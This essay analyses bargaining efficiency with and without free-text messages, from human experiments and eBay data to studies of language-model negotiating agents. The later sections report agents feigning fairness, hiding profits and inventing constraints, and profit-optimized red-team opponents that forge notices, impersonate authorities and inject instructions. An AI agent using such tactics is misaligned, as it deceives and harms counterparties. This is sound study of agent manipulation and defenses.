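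Without talk, the dealer asks for $46 and sells only to enthusiasts. If buyers first name their favorite color, the dealer can charge $40 when the car matches and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2. If the two colors are equally likely, lying neither helps nor hurts a buyer.

A field for the preferred color would convey the same information without free text. But asking about preferences can also hurt the buyer. In an example with two goods, asking which one the buyer values more raised the seller's average profit from $335 to $339 and lowered the buyer's gain from $15 to $11. Staying silent may not protect the buyer, because the seller can treat silence as one of the answers.

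### People who did better than the theoretical limit

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies to rational traders. In the double auction with limits spread evenly from $0 to $100, they can realize at most 84% of the surplus, with or without talk.

*Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) describes two pioneering studies that varied whether buyers and sellers could communicate. Both found signs that people exceeded the efficiency limit. One was Radner and Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. In the other, *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), paired buyers and sellers knew only their own price limits and could communicate before submitting sealed prices. Efficiency was highest when they talked face to face.

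McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in the same kind of auction. Communication again helped people do better than economic theory predicts.

Valley and colleagues found that talking pairs often agreed on one price that reflected both of their limits, and then both submitted it. Suppose the camera's seller has a limit of $60 and the buyer a limit of $70. Under the linear equilibrium, the seller asks for $65 and the buyer bids $55, so they don't trade and lose the $10 surplus. If they talk first and both submit $65, they trade.

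Once each expects the other to write $65, neither can gain by writing anything else. The chance to cheat comes earlier, when the buyer could falsely claim that its limit is $62. If everyone took full advantage of this, efficiency would fall back to 84% or less. So at least some people must have been more honest than self-interest required, or less skilled at lying.

### Where talk helped less

Results from face-to-face bargaining may not hold when people bargain digitally. In *Behind the Screens*, Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023) had people bargain either in person or through digital media. Digital bargaining reduced the share of efficient decisions by 22.5 percentage points and more than quadrupled self-regarding behavior. Experience did not remove the difference.

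Backus and colleagues cite other disappointing results. Moore and colleagues found in 1999 that electronic negotiation depended on rapport and on belonging to the same group. In a 2014 experiment by Ert and colleagues, the sender had a strong reason to mislead, as in the sale of a possibly defective car. Messages made people more suspicious and caused more negotiations to fail. Bolton and colleagues found drawbacks to communication among more than two players.

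The successful experiments also used an unusually strict comparison, in which pairs who could not talk had only one chance to name a price. Some of the benefit of talk may have come from having several rounds to reach an agreement, which typed offers also allow. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, found that protocols for bargaining with hidden bid amounts doubled efficiency compared with no bargaining. A fairer test of language would add it to a protocol that already allows counter-offers.

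### When eBay Germany added messages

eBay carried out such a test by accident. Its German site had started as a clone of the American one, and its Best Offer feature transmitted only numbers. On May 23, 2016, eBay began to let people on the German website attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer. Buyers using the mobile app could not send or read these messages.

Backus and colleagues studied 3.3 million negotiations from the four weeks before and the four weeks after the change. The negotiations involved 1.6 million buyers and 444,000 sellers, and 44% ended in a sale. The average asking price was about $100.

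Comparing negotiations with and without messages would be misleading, because people tend to write when a deal is difficult. Only 31% of buyers' messages and 23% of sellers' messages belonged to negotiations that ended in a sale. The study instead compared how the success rate changed on desktop and on mobile:

```
change on desktop                      +0.46 percentage points
change on mobile                       +0.06
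effect of making messages available     0.40
```

This method, called difference-in-differences, uses mobile buyers to estimate what would have happened on desktop without messages. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did in the six weeks before the change.

The 0.40-point effect looks tiny because only about 6% of desktop negotiations included a message. If messages affected only those negotiations, the whole effect came from them, which implies a gain of 7.4 percentage points in that group, or 7.7 after allowing for price, product category and other factors. Since 56% of all negotiations failed, a gain of 7.7 points means about 14% fewer failures.

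The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12 points. Backus and colleagues calculated that they would need 2.7 million negotiations for even a 50% chance of detecting an overall effect of half a point.

People started using messages within days, but the benefit grew over about four weeks. Sellers seem to have been learning what to write. Over ten weeks, repeat sellers' messages became more alike and changed less from week to week. Buyers' messages showed no such pattern, probably because few buyers sent more than one or two. Messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were also more likely to lead to a sale. The text analysis suggests that explaining a price by the seller's costs worked well and that gushing could backfire, but this analysis is only descriptive.

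The design leaves several questions open:

- **Which failures mattered.** The researchers could not see reservation prices, so they don't know how many of the failed negotiations should have succeeded. If only half should have, messages prevented a larger share of the harmful failures than 14%.
- **Who gained.** The main results concern whether a sale took place, not how the parties divided the surplus.
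- **What would happen if everyone wrote.** People chose whether to send a message, and they did so more often for expensive items and for cameras. The effect could be smaller for everyone else. Widespread use could also change list prices.
- **Why messages worked.** They may have persuaded people, answered questions about the item or made a refusal less rude. "Shipping" was among the ten most common words for both buyers and sellers, so some messages may have dealt with an issue that a typed field could cover.

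Ordinary bargaining falls well short of the theoretical limit on efficiency, so talk can prevent missed trades without exceeding that limit. Larsen estimated in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* that 17% to 24% of pairs in wholesale used-car negotiations failed to trade although both could have gained. Private information alone did not explain the loss.

Heddaya and colleagues (2023) also compared numbers with language, in a controlled experiment. People bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000, and both sides saw the same information about the house and recent sales nearby. The buyer's limit was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. One group exchanged only numerical offers, and the other could use ordinary language. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who later gave the same task to language models, report in *LLM Rationalis?* that the median price was $230,000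 in both human groups, halfway between the limits.

Language made no difference to the typical division of the surplus, but Heddaya and colleagues found that it made agreement more likely. People may have had little to talk about, since price was the only issue and both sides had seen the same facts. The task can't show what talk would add if, for example, the buyer needed to move in by a certain date.

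### Turning a promise into a field

Some useful talk consists of promises that a platform could enforce. Kuno found that Mercari buyers who promised to pay immediately got their discounts more often and backed out less.

A seller should accept a lower price from a buyer who will certainly pay. Suppose the camera's seller expects one buyer in five to back out, and a failed deal leaves it with a chance of another sale worth $10. A buyer who is certain to pay $80 gives the seller a gain of $20. Without that certainty, the price *p* has to satisfy:

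```
0.8 × (p − 60) + 0.2 × 10 = 20,   so p = $82.50
```

The pledge is worth $2.50 to the buyer. In Kuno's model, it also separates buyers by how much they value the item. Those who value it most pay the list price to avoid delay. The next group commits and asks for a discount, while buyers who value it less bargain but keep searching. Those who value it least move on to another seller.

A structured offer can make a buyer's promise to pay binding with a field such as "payment: on acceptance". This is better than a promise in free text, which the buyer can break. eBay has already introduced something similar, charging buyers automatically when a seller accepts their offer.

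In Kuno's simulation of a rule that made everyone commit, the overall gain was only a little over 1% of what the median buyer would pay, and the platform got about a fifth of it. Sellers who valued their phones most gained most, since they had suffered most from delays. Buyers lost regardless of how much they valued the phones, and those who valued them most lost most because they often paid the list price, which rose. An optional field would let buyers keep searching, but the simulation did not test one.

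Other kinds of talk can become fields too, though not all of them can be binding:

| What a person might say | Typed version | What makes it credible |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll pay right away" | Payment on acceptance | The platform takes the money |
| "This is my last offer" | A final-offer flag | The protocol blocks further offers |
| "I'd prefer the silver one" | A preferred color | A lie brings the buyer no gain |
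| "I paid $82 for it" | A cost field | Nothing, unless the seller attaches a receipt |

### Which benefits depend on honesty

The first two fields in the table would work equally well for software, because they don't rely on anyone's character. The unusually high efficiency in the laboratory may depend on it. Farrell and Rabin took an early report of such results as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Other researchers have found that people dislike lying or feel guilty about it. But people may also reveal too much because they start from the truth and think only a step or two ahead about how to exploit it. In that case, an agent that reasons further ahead might lose the benefit even if its designers didn't make it inclined to lie.

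Talk can help even when only some people are honest. Saran showed in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* that adding a small proportion of people who always reveal their limits and say they are keen could explain the laboratory results. In *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication*, Saran (2012) found that honest traders also make strategic traders exaggerate less. A strategic buyer who claims too low a limit may miss a good deal with an honest seller.

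By this argument, adding some honest agents to a market could make the rest behave better. The closest experiment offers little support for this, although it did not allow talk before bidding. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, sometimes matched people with a computer that always bid its true value or asked its true cost. More trades succeeded in some settings, but only because the computer was honest, as the people did not become more truthful.

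They also tested whether the wording of the form mattered. Some people answered honestly more often when it asked for their value or cost instead of a price, even though the trading rules were the same. The increase in honesty was too small to affect efficiency, and an agent with no reluctance to lie would have no reason to respond to the new wording.

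## Language-model agents with and without free text

Language models could bargain without free text by 2024. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) let two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra send only an offer, a counter-offer, an acceptance, a rejection on price, or a message ending the talks. Each agent also planned its move in words, but the software deleted the plan before passing the move on. The agents traded in about 92% of cases, and the price was typically about 9% of the surplus away from the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits. In the camera sale, that would be about $3.50 above or below $80.

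So models can bargain without words. To find out what words add, researchers have to run the same negotiation in both formats.

### One supply contract in two formats

The largest such comparison is in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60 a unit. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Their expected profits are:

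```
buyer:   60 × expected sales − payment
seller:  payment − 30 × quantity
```

The payment cancels out when we add these together, so it only divides the surplus, as the price does in the camera sale. The quantity determines the size of the surplus. An extra unit gains $30 if it sells and loses $30 if it doesn't, so the best order equals average demand. That order creates a surplus of about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low. If the agents compromised on 60 units, they would lose about $366 of the surplus in either case, so it matters whether the seller finds out what the buyer knows.

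Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against copies of themselves for up to ten rounds. In one version, each offer had typed fields for the quantity and payment and came with a short message. The other version removed the message. Each version had 2,160 negotiations. Because both versions used typed offers, the experiment measures the effect of adding text to typed offers and does not compare them with pure chat.

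The researchers sorted each company's models into three tiers. Here are the results with and without messages:

| Models | Agreement, with → without | Efficiency, with → without | Rounds, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% → 100.0% | 98.9% → 98.3% | 3.25 → 3.23 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% → 98.8% | 96.4% → 92.5% | 2.93 → 3.39 |
| Baseline | 96.8% → 90.6% | 91.0% → 87.7% | 2.75 → 2.81 |
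| All | 98.9% → 96.4% | 95.4% → 92.8% | 2.98 → 3.15 |

All three overall differences are statistically significant but small. A loss of 2.6 percentage points would cost the two sides of the camera sale a combined $1.04. The extra 0.17 rounds would waste a little under 2% of the surplus at a discount factor of 0.9, and almost nothing if a round takes only seconds.

Two models account for most of the lost efficiency. Without messages, Qwen3-32B fell from 96.1% to 85.7% and GPT-4o-mini from 84.6% to 74.7%. The other seven lost an average of 0.4 points, and two of them, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen2.5-14B, did slightly better without messages.

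Without messages, the mid-tier and baseline models also lost surplus in different ways. Baseline models reached agreement less often, but dividing efficiency by the agreement rate suggests that the deals they reached were no worse. Mid-tier models still agreed almost every time but chose worse quantities.

The loss also depended on how patient the agents were. The prompts gave both sides' discount factors. Efficiency fell by only 0.5 points when both were 0.9. When the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, it fell by 4.8 points, and agreement dropped from 99.3% to 94.6%. This may be because an impatient buyer loses the most when a misunderstanding takes another round to fix, but the experiment did not test this.

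### Why stronger models lost so little

The messages did contain useful information. A separate language model classified the buyers' messages and found that about half of them truthfully stated or implied whether demand was high or low. Buyers with high demand pretended it was low in about 4% of their messages.

But the quantity field can reveal the same thing. When buyers made the first offer, they asked for an average of 77.8 units if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, so a seller could infer the buyer's type from the number alone. Sellers that made the first offer had no such clue and proposed an average of 60.5 units. Removing messages lowered efficiency by 3.2 points when sellers opened and by 2.0 when buyers did. The larger loss when sellers opened is consistent with messages helping sellers find the right quantity, but the 1.2-point gap is small enough that it could be due to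 chance.

The schema also had a field for everything that affected the surplus, so neither side could gain by raising an issue the designers had forgotten, such as the right of return that the camera's buyer wanted. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about contracts with missing fields, where free text should help much more.

### How the division changed

Averaged over all nine models, the buyer's share of the surplus barely moved when messages disappeared, from 53.5% to 54.8%. That average hides changes in opposite directions:

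| Model | Buyer's share with messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% |

The two smaller OpenAI models shifted toward the buyer, and the two Gemini 3 models shifted toward the seller. The other five showed no detectable change. The evidence for a shift is weakest for Gemini-3-Pro (p = 0.033), whose result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine models. GPT-4o-mini's large shift is hard to interpret because its buyers accepted a loss in about a third of deals when they had messages.

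In the camera sale, shifts of this size would save the buyer's principal $3.76 if both agents ran on GPT-5-mini and cost it $2.20 if both ran on Gemini-3-Flash. So a principal can't assume that a ban on free text favors buyers or sellers. The principal would have to test the models involved, preferably against each other, since here each model faced only a copy of itself.

The patience levels set in the prompts and the choice of model affected the buyer's share more than free text did. With messages, the buyer's average share was 40% when the prompts made the buyer much less patient than the seller, and 71% when they did the reverse. Qwen3-Max buyers took about 91% of the surplus with or without messages, so the buyers' messages don't explain why Qwen3-Max sellers conceded so much.

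The agents used their messages to posture. The classifier compared these messages with the agents' private reasoning. In 56% of turns, it flagged an appeal to fairness from an agent whose private reasoning was purely self-interested. It flagged agents hiding or understating their expected profit in 14% of turns and inventing a constraint in 9%. Nobody checked these labels against human judgments, so the percentages are rough. Still, most models divided the surplus in much the same way without free text.

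### Deals that lose money

Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money. In the version with messages, one side still lost money in 6.5% of deals. The rate was 0.0% for flagship models, 0.6% for mid-tier models and 19.2% for baseline models.

GPT-4o-mini had the worst rate, at 36.2%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. These were the only two models in the study that don't reason before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model that does reason first, had a rate of 2.9%.

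Buyers paid more than their expected revenue in 109 of the 138 bad deals, and sellers sold below cost in the other 29. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left a small profit. Its expected revenue was $2,160.63, so it stood to lose $239.37. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

All of these contracts had typed fields for quantity and payment, so typed fields don't prevent bad deals unless ordinary code also checks the profit. Because these rates come from negotiations with messages, they can't show whether messages made losses more likely.

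Typed fields can also be ambiguous. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini put the price per unit in the field for the total payment, and the researchers had to correct the figures. In a real purchase, a seller could have accepted the wrong amount.

### Two small models and a faulty parser

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* compared typed offers with pure chat. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. If each took all of the good it preferred, they would earn 400 points together. Splitting both goods evenly, the deal that looks fairest, would earn only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

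There were three conditions. In the first, agents chatted freely with only a general goal. In the second, they used typed offers, acceptances and exits. The third added software that checked each message before delivery. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each played 30 trials per condition against copies of themselves:

| Model | Format | Trials ending in a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
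|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| | Typed | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| | Typed and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Chat | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| | Typed | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| | Typed and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

In chat, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B both did about as well as they would have by splitting everything evenly. Typed offers improved Scout's deals by 7.4 points, which is unlikely to be chance, but made no real difference to Llama 3.1 8B's.

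It is unclear whether removing the text caused Llama 4 Scout's improvement. The chatting agents had no turn structure and no prompt to look for trades across the two goods, so several things changed at once. Having to enter separate numbers for A and B may itself remind an agent that it can trade one for the other.

The paper's firmest conclusion is that checking made the results less variable. The standard deviation fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B, but the fall for Llama 4 Scout, from 6.6 to 5.8 points, is too small to distinguish from chance with 30 trials.

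A study can easily exaggerate the benefit of structure if it fails to count some of the deals made in free text. An early run found that only 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's chats ended in a deal, but the simple program that searched the chats for an acceptance had missed some. After the researchers fixed the program and ran the trials again, the rate was 90%.

They then read the three remaining failures. One agent had written that 60 units of A and 40 of B was "the agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word, ACCEPT. Another had put ACCEPT on the same line as the terms, where the program did not check for it. Only the third was confused, adding ACCEPT to its own counter-offer. The real success rate was therefore about 97%, and the apparent advantage of typed offers shrank from 30 percentage points to about 3.

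The 70% figure did not accurately measure how well the agents bargained, but a business that lets agents chat could have the same trouble acting on what they write.

In a planned task, three agents, each knowing only its own costs, had to divide five jobs and all accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, at 52.2% efficiency, before the researchers reached their daily limit for using the models. The prompts also asked for typed messages in the intended free-text condition, so the task offered no comparison between formats. The low success rate does suggest that a schema isn't enough for small models to solve a hard coordination problem.

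The sealed-bid test had no free-text version either. Three bidders valued an item at $40, $65 and $90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Llama 4 Scout's highest-value bidder bid exactly $90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B's did so in one of 30, and its bids ranged from $75 to $100.

These errors were harmless as long as the other bidders bid their values, because all those bids were above $65. A strategy-proof auction can therefore protect a principal from some of its agent's mistakes, although the $100 bid would have lost money against a rival bidding $95.

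We can learn very little about current agents from these results. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and both models are far weaker than those a business would now choose for negotiation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro reached agreement every time in the supply-contract experiment, with or without messages, so typed offers could not have raised the agreement rate. The lesson about the parser should remain useful for longer than the efficiency figures.

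### The house sale

The limits in the house sale were $225,000 and $235,000, and people settled at a median of $230,000 in both formats. Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, and each model again played against itself.

The format hardly affected the price. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus, whether they used ordinary language or only numerical offers. The median for GPT-4.1-nano was $228,500 with language and $228,000 without, and for o4-mini it was $226,300 and $226,000. Negotiations were 0.2 to 0.6 turns shorter without language. Median prices don't measure whether more talks failed in one format than in the other.

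When they could use language, sellers using three of the four models often disclosed their limits early, despite instructions not to. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers also did this when they could send only numbers. Offering the house for $225,000, the seller's limit, reveals that limit as clearly as stating it in a sentence.

Information from the principal seemed to matter more than the format. Shah and colleagues ran six versions of the sale, varying how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six when it had no description of the house and nearby sales, and at medians between $230,000 and $233,800 when it had one. The description did not come from the counterpart, so a principal could supply it even under a protocol that bans free text.

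All four models are now out of date. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models did not negotiate better, but they compared only small models of roughly the same generation. Later experiments with a wider range of models found large differences in how well they negotiated.

### Binding offers beside messages

In the system built by Bergemann and colleagues, agents use separate software tools to make an offer, accept or reject the other side's offer, send a message in ordinary language, look up past market prices, wait for a reply or end the talks. An agent can use up to three tools in a turn, and the negotiation lasts at most ten rounds. Only the offer tool can create a binding price, so no parser has to search the messages for a deal.

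The tournament matched five models in every combination, with each playing both buyer and seller over the same 600 products. For 400 of the products, some price would have benefited both sides. For the other 200, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at an average of 3.04 times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, closing 95.6% of the worthwhile sales and taking 77% of the surplus. On those terms, it would open at about $182 for the camera and settle near $91.

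Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, which left it with only 24.3% of the surplus. It also closed the fewest deals, 86.4%, despite its concessions. As a seller, it closed 94.9% of deals and took 57.6% of the surplus, so its weakness was specific to buying.

When no price could benefit both sides, sellers accepted less than their limits in 5% of negotiations with o3 as the buyer, compared with 0.4% or less against any other buyer. Against o3, GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 9.5%, while o3 as a seller never did.

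These sales were binding and correctly recorded, but they lost money for the principal. We can't tell whether o3's prices or its messages led the sellers to make them, because every agent could write freely and the prompts encouraged pressure tactics. The negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran without messages suggest that prices alone can produce most of this effect.

### Changing the words while keeping the offers

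A cleaner test would hold the offers fixed and change only the wording. Two buyer agents could receive the same offers for the camera ($95, then $90, then $86). One would see only the prices, while the other would also read that another buyer was coming at noon. If the second agent paid more on average, the wording would be the cause.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a simulator in which each language model negotiates with a counterpart that follows fixed rules. The counterpart has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance. Separate settings control the mood and attitude of its messages without changing the price it offers.

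Four of its six types of counterpart differ in how strongly they respond to the agent's recent moves and in whether their words reliably indicate their stance. Comparing these types can help show whether an agent uses honest cues. A fifth type adds random noise to its prices. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents and found that leading models almost always closed deals when a deal was possible, but differed in how much surplus they captured and how well they used the counterpart's cues.

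The sixth type, Adversarial, is the most relevant to manipulation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of words because it also bargains harder and is more likely to have an aggressive stance. An agent that does badly against it may be responding to its prices rather than its pressuring messages. The simulator separates words from offers, so a cleaner test should be possible: keep the bargaining rules the same and compare neutral messages with pressuring ones.

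The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran provides a different kind of evidence about wording. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the published version covers 182,812 negotiations and prompts from 286 people. In their summary of the results, Shah and colleagues report that warm agents reached agreement more often and were better at finding gains when there were several issues to settle. But the entrants wrote their own prompts, so warm agents may have differed from the rest in other ways too. All the agents could also write freely, so the finding concerns which wording works best. Warm wording could help even if removing free text altogether would do little harm.

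### No manipulative counterpart

Here are the studies side by side:

| Study | Formats | Main result | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Typed offers with and without messages | Efficiency fell from 95.4% to 92.8% without messages | A copy of the same model |
| *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* | Chat and typed offers | Typed offers improved one small model's deals but not the other's | A copy of the same model |
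| Shah and colleagues | Ordinary language and numbers alone | Median prices differed by $500 or less | A copy of the same model |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Typed offers beside messages | The most aggressive opener did best | Five models in all pairings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Typed offers beside messages | Leading models closed deals but differed in surplus | A simulator, with one adversarial type |
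| Deng and colleagues | Typed offers only | Trade in about 92% of cases | A copy of the same model |

The first three experiments compared formats, but none included a counterpart built to manipulate. Their agents sometimes misled each other, but nobody designed them to invent legal caps or inject instructions. They therefore measure most of what text contributes to a deal but very little of the harm it can do. Liu's tests included a scripted manipulator but had no version without text for comparison.

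We can at least estimate how much manipulation it would take to cancel out the benefit of messages. Suppose a manipulator that succeeds takes the principal's entire gain, and that this can happen only through text. Let *q* be the share of all negotiations in which it happens. Using the average efficiencies from the supply-contract experiment, the two formats break even when:

```
0.954 × (1 − q) = 0.928,   so q = 2.7%
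```

For flagship models, which gained less from messages, the break-even point is only 0.6%.

If a principal's agent fell for 5% of attacks, the lowest rate for injected instructions in Liu's tests, messages would do more harm than good on average only if more than half of its counterparts attacked. At the highest rate, 57%, one attacker in every 21 counterparts would be enough. Attacks might be rarer than that among colleagues trading used goods, but I would not assume so in an open market where anyone can run an agent.

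This estimate makes text look worse than it is in some ways, because many successful manipulations take only part of the gain and agents can also manipulate each other with numbers. It also leaves out the surplus that agents could recover through text when the schema lacks a field. In the camera sale, the missing right of return alone was worth $7, while messages would add only $1.04 at the rate in the supply-contract experiment.

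An experiment could replace these assumptions by testing the same agents with and without free text, against both an ordinary counterpart and a manipulative one, for four conditions in all. The manipulator would need as much practice with numbers as with words. Otherwise the version without text would look safe only because the manipulator had less practice at exploiting it.

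## Manipulation that survives structured offers

A counterpart limited to typed offers still controls its prices and timing. It may also fill in text fields, open extra accounts or coordinate with other sellers. Measuring the damage from these tactics requires a counterpart that has practiced exploiting agents, and one group of researchers has built several.

### Opponents trained only for profit

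In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the opponent and searched for the prompt that earned it the most money against a fixed target model. In each round, a program wrote variations on the best prompts so far, played them against the target and kept the most profitable ones. Nobody told the opponent to deceive, and no judge labeled its tactics.

The search covered six target models and four games. One game was a trade worth $80 to the buyer that cost the seller $40, so the surplus was $40, as in the camera sale. These are the opponent's average gains:

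| Target | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $29.10 | $60.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | $25.65 | $48.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $24.55 | $48.50 |
| GLM-4.6 | $24.80 | $45.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | $19.68 | $40.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $17.85 | $36.75 |

A gain above $40 means the target lost money on average, although it could have refused to deal and lost nothing. Ordinary code that rejects losing deals would have prevented those losses. It would have helped GPT-5.2 less, because that model mostly avoided losses but still let the opponent take about 92% of the surplus.

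The agents could send free text alongside their typed moves, and many of the tactics depended on it. Some opponents forged official notices or invented penalties for haggling. In a first-price auction where the item was worth $30 to both bidders, opponents talked some targets into bidding almost nothing. Other tactics, such as an extreme first offer or a series of slowly rising bids to find the seller's limit, needed only prices. Wang and colleagues write that the opponents relied mainly on ordinary negotiating tactics, but in several of the message groups they describe, opponents impersonate an authority or inject instructions. The results do not separate the gains from each tactic, so we can't tell how much the targets would have saved if only typed offers had been allowed.

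The same episodes were also useful for defense. Each target model summarized its worst losses as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to its prompt. In a game about splitting 100 points, the rules turned GPT-5.2's average loss of 13.1 points into a gain of 9.3, and the other five targets also moved from losses to gains. These tests used the same opponent that had caused the losses. Early tests against newly optimized opponents also went well in most cases, but a minority of targets needed further rounds.

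### Extreme openings

An opening offer can pull the final price toward itself even if nobody would accept that offer. This effect, called anchoring, needs only the price field.

In the supply-contract experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the final payment stayed close to the first proposal when the buyer opened, and less close when the seller opened. These correlations don't prove that the first number caused the result, because an agent that opens aggressively may also concede less later.

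*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested anchoring with a camera that had an initial price of either $550 or $520. Buyers paid less on average when they made the first offer. Small models such as GPT-4o-mini sometimes mistakenly followed a bid with a lower one. A gateway that enforced the monotonic concession rule would block these lower bids.

Two agents conceded unevenly in a sample negotiation from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of anchoring. The seller asked $2,850 for an apartment and the buyer bid $1,530. The seller then lowered the price by $100, and the buyer raised its bid by $570.

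Newer models can still do very badly against a high opening offer. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a seller agent always opened above the buyer's limit, with up to ten rounds to reach a deal. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the buyer. They closed nearly every deal but gave the seller almost all of the surplus.

GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed back properly in 95% of the sales. The three newer models bargained diligently but still got poor prices in about 90% of sales. Telling the agents to fight for their principals helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its share of the surplus by 12 percentage points, or $4.80 in the camera sale. Microsoft did not test modest opening offers for comparison, so we don't know how much of the loss came from the opening offer.

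Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly contrary result in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, where models held firm against anchoring. But they counted an agent as vulnerable only if it accepted a deal worse than no deal. A buyer agent that paid $99 for the camera would pass that test and score close to zero in *SocialReasoning-Bench*.

A schema could limit opening offers to a range around recent market prices, but someone has to choose the range, and a bad choice would exclude unusual items. Alternatively, both agents could submit their first offers at the same time, so that neither offer could influence the other, but each agent would still see the other's number before making a second offer.

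### Feigned patience

An agent can also gain by looking more patient than it is. Suppose the camera's buyer makes the first offer and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so Rubinstein's model gives a price of $78.95. If the buyer could convince the seller that its discount factor was 0.99, the price would fall to $63.30.

With typed offers, the buyer can't say it is patient, so it has to show patience by refusing offers. But a refusal is credible only if the buyer loses something by refusing, and a software agent loses almost nothing by refusing a hundred offers unless its principal needs the camera soon. The seller should therefore treat an agent's refusals as weaker evidence of patience than a person's.

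The supply-contract experiment can't show how well such a bluff works, because both agents knew how patient the other was. A fee for each round would penalize refusals. A short deadline would too, but it would also favor whoever makes the last offer.

### Probing for a limit

For a single posted price, the buyer agent's best rule is to accept anything at or below its limit. Against a series of prices, the same rule lets the seller find that limit:

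| Seller's ask | Buyer's reply | What the seller can infer |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | Refuse | The limit is below $120 |
| $115 | Refuse | The limit is below $115 |
| $110 | Refuse | The limit is below $110 |
| $105 | Refuse | The limit is below $105 |
| $100 | Accept | The limit is from $100 to $104 |

The buyer pays $100 and gains nothing. With $5 steps and whole-dollar prices, a buyer that follows this rule cannot gain more than $4 against a seller that starts high enough and is willing to go low enough.

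Binding offers make probing slower. In a chat, the seller could ask whether the buyer would pay $80, hear yes and then ask about $90. If the buyer answered honestly, six such questions would be enough to find its limit among the 41 whole-dollar prices from $60 to $100. With binding offers, the seller has to start at $100 and work down, because the buyer could accept an offer of $80 and end the negotiation.

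A cap on the number of offers also helps. A seller allowed only four asks might try $100, $90, $80 and $70. A buyer with a limit of $99 would then pay $90 and keep $9, but the camera's buyer would still pay its full limit of $100.

The buyer's principal can also set a lower acceptance price than its real limit. If the agent accepts nothing above $85, a seller lowering its price in steps of $5 ends up at $85, and the buyer pays $15 less than its real limit. But the buyer loses any camera whose seller needs between $86 and $100. An agent can also make its limit harder to infer by sometimes refusing an acceptable price, but it risks losing the deal.

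### Answering first

Suppose three sellers offer the same camera for $90, $84 and $72, and their offers arrive in that order. An agent that accepts the first offer overpays by $18, even though nobody has deceived it.

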